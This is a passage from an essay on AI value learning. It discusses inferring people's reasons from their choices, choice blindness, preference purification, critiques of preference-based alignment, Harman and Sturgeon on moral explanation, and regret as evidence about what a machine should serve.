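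Explanations were attractive mainly because they should carry over to new situations, as Miriam's dislike of flu does. Written personas did badly at this. When the current conversation was unlike a person's earlier ones, the accuracy of SynthesizeMe and Balepur and colleagues' method dropped by 14 to 18 points, compared with 4 for EpiPersona. This may be because these personas mostly describe tastes and not the reasons for them. Someone described as preferring short answers may want them because they are reading on a phone at work, and may want long ones at home. A persona that included this reason might carry over better, but a handful of choices may not be enough to reveal it.

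### Reasons inside a fitted model

Explanations can also help determine which features of the options a fitted model relies on. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model, which represents each option as thousands of numbers, lacks this common sense and treats every difference between two options as a possible reason for the choice.

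Their method asks a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then has it condense the reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, humour and action. A program works out how much of each dimension every option has, and then estimates from a person's choices how much each one matters to that person. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, but splits the difference between two options' scores into the dimensions:

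r(A) − r(B) = θ₁u₁ + … + θ_Ku_K

Here u₁ is how much more of the first dimension A has than B, θ₁ is the weight the person gives that dimension, and K is the number of dimensions. The language model supplies the possible reasons for a choice, and the person's choices determine the weights. Suppose a viewer's weight is 2 for emotional depth and −1 for action, and film A has 0.5 more depth and 0.3 more action than film B. The sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the viewer should prefer A with 67% probability.

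The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the program predicted each one from the other 19. It did 8.1 percentage points better on dilemmas and 6.8 points better on films with the ten dimensions than with ten random directions.

Principal components analysis, which finds the ten directions along which the options differ most, is a stronger baseline than random directions. The dimensions based on reasons predicted choices better than this baseline on dilemmas and about equally well on films, although they captured only about half as much of the variation between options. This is the best evidence so far that reasons written by a language model help predict choices the learner hasn't seen. It supports using these reasons to narrow down what might matter to someone, but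 not trusting the model's account of why that person made a particular choice.

After each choice, the program also displayed three things it had inferred about the participant, such as a liking for emotional films, and the researchers let one group remove any that were wrong. These corrections raised accuracy by another 4.5 points on dilemmas but didn't improve it on films. Even so, participants clearly preferred the program's summary of their film tastes when it included their corrections.

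### People explaining choices they didn't make

Psychologists have found something similar in experiments on choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People missed most of these swaps and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had.

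Like the language model with its two answers, these people could explain either choice. That is a reason not to treat a person's explanation, or their approval of a machine's explanation, as proof of why they chose as they did. People may still know their own reasons in some cases, since choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less than choosing a career.

Predicting later choices is a better test, but it can also mislead. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people who had received the wrong photograph and then chose again between the same two faces became more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected. If a machine persuaded Ben that he had bought anchovies because he liked them, that explanation might predict his next purchase even if it was wrong about the first.

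## Whether the goals that explain a choice are the values to serve

A machine that has found the true explanation of a person's behavior still has to decide whether to help them achieve the goal in that explanation. Three cases show why this can be hard.

De Font-Reaulx ends his paper with the case of a man who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. In a second case, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a donor gives to the poor conspicuously but does little good, so wanting to look generous explains the gifts better than caring about the poor does. In a third, a woman takes an addictive drug most days but wishes she didn't crave it and keeps trying to quit.

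De Font-Reaulx's formula for the value of an outcome shows what is at issue for the smoker. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to him and a serious illness −100. He thinks that smoking raises his risk of serious illness by one percentage point, when it really raises it by 20. Then smoking is worth

5 − 100 × 0.01 = +4

to him as things stand, and

5 − 100 × 0.20 = −15

with true beliefs. A machine that understood why he smokes could calculate both numbers, and its explanation would be correct whichever one it acted on.

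### Serving the goals behind the behaviour

A machine could help people achieve whatever goals actually motivate them. The best argument for this is that nobody else has to judge which of those goals are respectable. If the machine overruled a donor's vanity, somebody would have to decide that vanity doesn't count, and that person would often work for the company that built the machine.

But an explanation usually contains several goals. The smoker wants cigarettes because he enjoys smoking and thinks it does little harm to his health, which he also cares about. A machine that served his immediate goal would buy him cigarettes, while one that served the goals behind it would look for something he enjoys that won't make him ill. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the general problem that people have preferences at several levels, and it is unclear which level should have authority.

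The drug user also acts on more than one goal. Her craving explains why she takes the drug, and her wish to quit explains why she sometimes throws her supply away. A machine that served whichever goal she acted on more often would fetch her the drug, even though she may act on the craving only because it is strong.

### Correcting people's mistakes

Another option is to serve what people would want if they had true beliefs and made no errors. Ben is the easiest case. If he misread a label and bought anchovies instead of tuna, nobody thinks a helper should put anchovies in his sandwich. The smoker also acts on a false belief, but Ben will discover his mistake when he opens the can, while the smoker may notice nothing wrong for thirty years. A machine that served the smoker's corrected wishes might have to act against his actual ones for all that time. Telling him about the risk would remove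 the conflict if he believed it. If he didn't, the machine would still have to choose between his actual wishes and his corrected ones, and it is hard to say which it should serve.

Behavioural economists have developed this approach, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reviews several versions. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want governments to "nudge" people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from how they gamble, assuming that people prefer more money to less. If a man bets as though a fair coin lands heads 70% of the time, they attribute a mistaken belief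 to him and work out how he would have bet without it. The smoker's −15 comes from the same kind of correction.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach pictures a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, whose faults stop the agent from getting what it wants. Value learners that infer people's biases use a similar picture, with the reward function as the inner agent's wishes and the planner as the shell. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no evidence for such an agent. System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking that might seem to be the inner agent, evolved on top of older, automatic processes, and they see no reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

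In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug first, would sell it for a median of $7.12. Having just received a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

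Perfect reasoning may not determine how much weight a person should give to health over enjoyment, though defenders of purification might expect it to. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge need not tell him how to weigh one against the other. He could keep taking whichever is nearer the front without making any error. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for a machine to discover.

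Infante and colleagues still accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same electricity are probably making a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price, whatever anyone thinks of them. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit as having two systems, one that plans ahead and one that responds to cues.

The smoker's false belief also looks like a clear mistake, because he would state it if asked. Other corrections rely on false beliefs that nobody holds. In one version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, and expected utility theory rules out that combination. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues would correct such choices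 by fitting a formula in which people distort probabilities, and then removing the distortion. Yet the experimenter has just told these people the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly, so the formula describes what they choose but not how they reason.

This favours the explanatory view, which requires a believable mechanism as well as a good fit. A machine has much better grounds for correcting a mistake that somebody really made than one assumed only to make an equation work. Even then, correcting the smoker's belief gives a clear answer only if he has a settled view of how much risk the pleasure is worth, and in that respect he may be no better placed than SuperReasoner.

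*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the doubtful psychological assumption of an inner agent, on the view that rationality depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on how the person reasons. But clashing attitudes can usually be made to fit together in more than one way. For example, a person could consistently value the mug at either price.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the same methods. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might fit a consistent model to the patient's inconsistent survey answers to reach a decision, without claiming that the model shows what the patient really wanted. A machine could do the same when ordering lunch for Joe in his absence, but it would have no grounds for telling him he was wrong if he came back and chose the cake.

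### What people endorse, and what they could justify

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. It uses "values" for the concepts people apply when they judge their options, such as honesty, health or beauty. People construct their preferences from these values and their other reasons, so a machine that learns only the preferences lacks the information to extend them to new situations in ways people would endorse.

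They describe a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, tries to weigh those judgements against one another, and then acts. The second step can fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better, and may not think them equally good. A reward function that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

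If people's reasons matter more than their preferences, perhaps a machine should serve what they would endorse after reflection. This works for the drug user, who has thought about her craving and rejects it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution. Values can also drift, or change because people decide to live differently or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In such cases the new values needn't be better informed than the old ones, and reflection doesn't show which to serve.

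The result of reflection may also depend on how a person reasons. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, first made the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and decided that his choice in the second pair had been an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this train of thought led to the one correct answer.

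A machine could also influence how people form their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* warns that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. For example, if a machine talked the drug user into being content with her habit, she would then endorse her craving.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose holding a machine to the standards of its role. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, admitting uncertainty about what people want, leaving hard choices to them, and letting their values change without manipulating them. A good assistant also recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and respects the interests of others. On this view, a machine should probably tell the smoker the truth and then leave the decision to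 him. It could keep helping the drug user quit even when she asks for the drug during a craving. For the donor, it could look for a gift that is both conspicuous and effective, so that it wouldn't have to decide which goal matters more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI system affects negotiate its standards, and they favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject. This gives a say to people whom an explanation of the donor's behaviour leaves out. The poor, for example, could reasonably object to a rule that lets assistants steer donations towards whichever charity offers the biggest plaque.

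Later papers mostly accept the criticism of preferences but differ over what should replace them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises training on human feedback for treating deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the trained model keeps optimising for what people preferred when developers collected the data. *Position* (2026) proposes aligning AI with what people aspire to on reflection, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm societies. It gives the example that people reflecting on the AI they want would choose an accurate one over one that flatters them.

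A defender of preferences could reply that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are criticizing a thin notion of preference. Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of the options after considering everything they think relevant, which already includes their values and reasons. But few people have ranked their options that thoroughly. Hausman thinks that satisfying people's preferences usually contributes to their well-being, because most people have reasonable beliefs about what will be good for them. But he denies that the two are the same, even when the preferences are informed and rational.

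One difficulty with the proposal to negotiate standards is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that machines could follow the norms people *would* agree to, and that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. The second point is persuasive, but working out what people would agree to requires predicting a negotiation that never took place. That seems about as hard as predicting what someone would endorse on reflection, an idea Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider too abstract to put into practice as it stands.

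### Harman and Sturgeon on moral explanation

All these proposals concern what a machine ought to do, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether explanations can support such conclusions. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral beliefs can't be supported in the way scientific beliefs are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the argument. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," the proton helps to explain why she thinks so. If somebody sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong, the children's actions and the onlooker's moral outlook seem to explain the thought completely, whether or not the act really is wrong.

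Harman claimed that protons help to explain our observations but moral facts don't. He accepted that people make moral observations, and that the physicist relies on background beliefs as much as the onlooker does.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 with a test. If a fact is irrelevant to explaining something, that thing would have happened even without the fact. Sturgeon argued that the onlooker probably wouldn't have thought the act wrong if it hadn't been, because the children would then have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat. He also argued that if Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews. Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his orders, whether or not we call them depraved. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reports Sturgeon's answer that having those beliefs and desires is what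 made Hitler depraved, so the moral fact isn't separate from the psychological ones.

We could also run the test by keeping everything the children do the same and imagining only that it isn't wrong. The onlooker would still think it wrong, so the moral fact now seems irrelevant. Sturgeon granted this but argued that protons fail the same test. If the physicist's theories were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen a proton.

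The dispute continues, and Tilley (2020) describes Harman's challenge as widely influential. But the two positions have much the same consequence for a value learner. If Harman is right, explaining what people do never shows what a machine ought to do for them, and if Sturgeon is right, it can do so only with the help of moral assumptions. For example, Sturgeon could explain Hitler's orders by Hitler's depravity because he assumed that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions.

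In the drug user's case, one machine might assume that people deserve help with the goals they endorse and not with the cravings they reject, while another might assume that they deserve help with whatever they want at the time. Both could know everything about her psychology and make identical predictions about her, so nothing she did would show which assumption was right. An explanation of her behaviour describes her psychology, but the machines need a further premise to infer what they should do.

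Defining "what she ought to have help with" as "what she would want with true beliefs" would let a machine investigate it like any other psychological fact. But the definition would itself be the further premise needed to close the gap, and people who think the smoker should get his cigarettes would reject it.

### Regret as evidence

Defenders of the explanatory view can reasonably reply that endorsements and regrets need explaining too. The woman's desire for the drug explains why she takes it, but not why she throws it away, avoids the street where she used to buy it, and feels miserable after each relapse. A machine that had to explain all of this would attribute to her both a craving and a wish to quit, and would learn that she disowns the craving.

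The same approach can help separate sincere statements from insincere ones. The donor says they care about the poor, but somebody who wanted to look generous would say so too. If people who care and people who want to look generous would each say it 95% of the time, the remark doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. A gift that nobody else could find out about is much better evidence. If people who care make such a gift 30% of the time and people who want to look generous make one 3% of the time, the gift raises the odds that the donor cares tenfold.

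*Normative assumptions*, an essay on what regret reveals about people's rewards, suggests asking people further questions about their regrets and looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. But it treats the accuracy of regret as a normative assumption. Such an assumption works like an extra update after Bayes' rule, changing the odds between explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. Even when better evidence shows that the drug user's regret is sincere, it can't show that the regret should take priority over an equally real craving.

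Most people would grant that premise in her case, but it is less convincing in others. Suppose a woman grew up believing that dancing is a sin. She dances at a wedding, sincerely regrets it for weeks, and asks her machine to hide future invitations from her. The explanation has the same form as the drug user's: she has an urge, rejects it, and regrets acting on it. Yet many people who would want a machine to help the drug user quit would hesitate to let it keep this woman away from weddings.

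They might say that her regret rests on a false belief, as the smoker's habit does. Medical evidence can show that the smoker is wrong about his health. But to correct the dancer, a machine would have to know that dancing isn't a sin, and it couldn't learn that by explaining her behaviour, even if it took all her regret into account.

The machine could also ask other people what a good assistant would do for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on judgements of this kind, which at least lets people see the premise and argue about it. But if the machine asked only her neighbours, who grew up with the same belief, they would probably tell it to hide the invitations.
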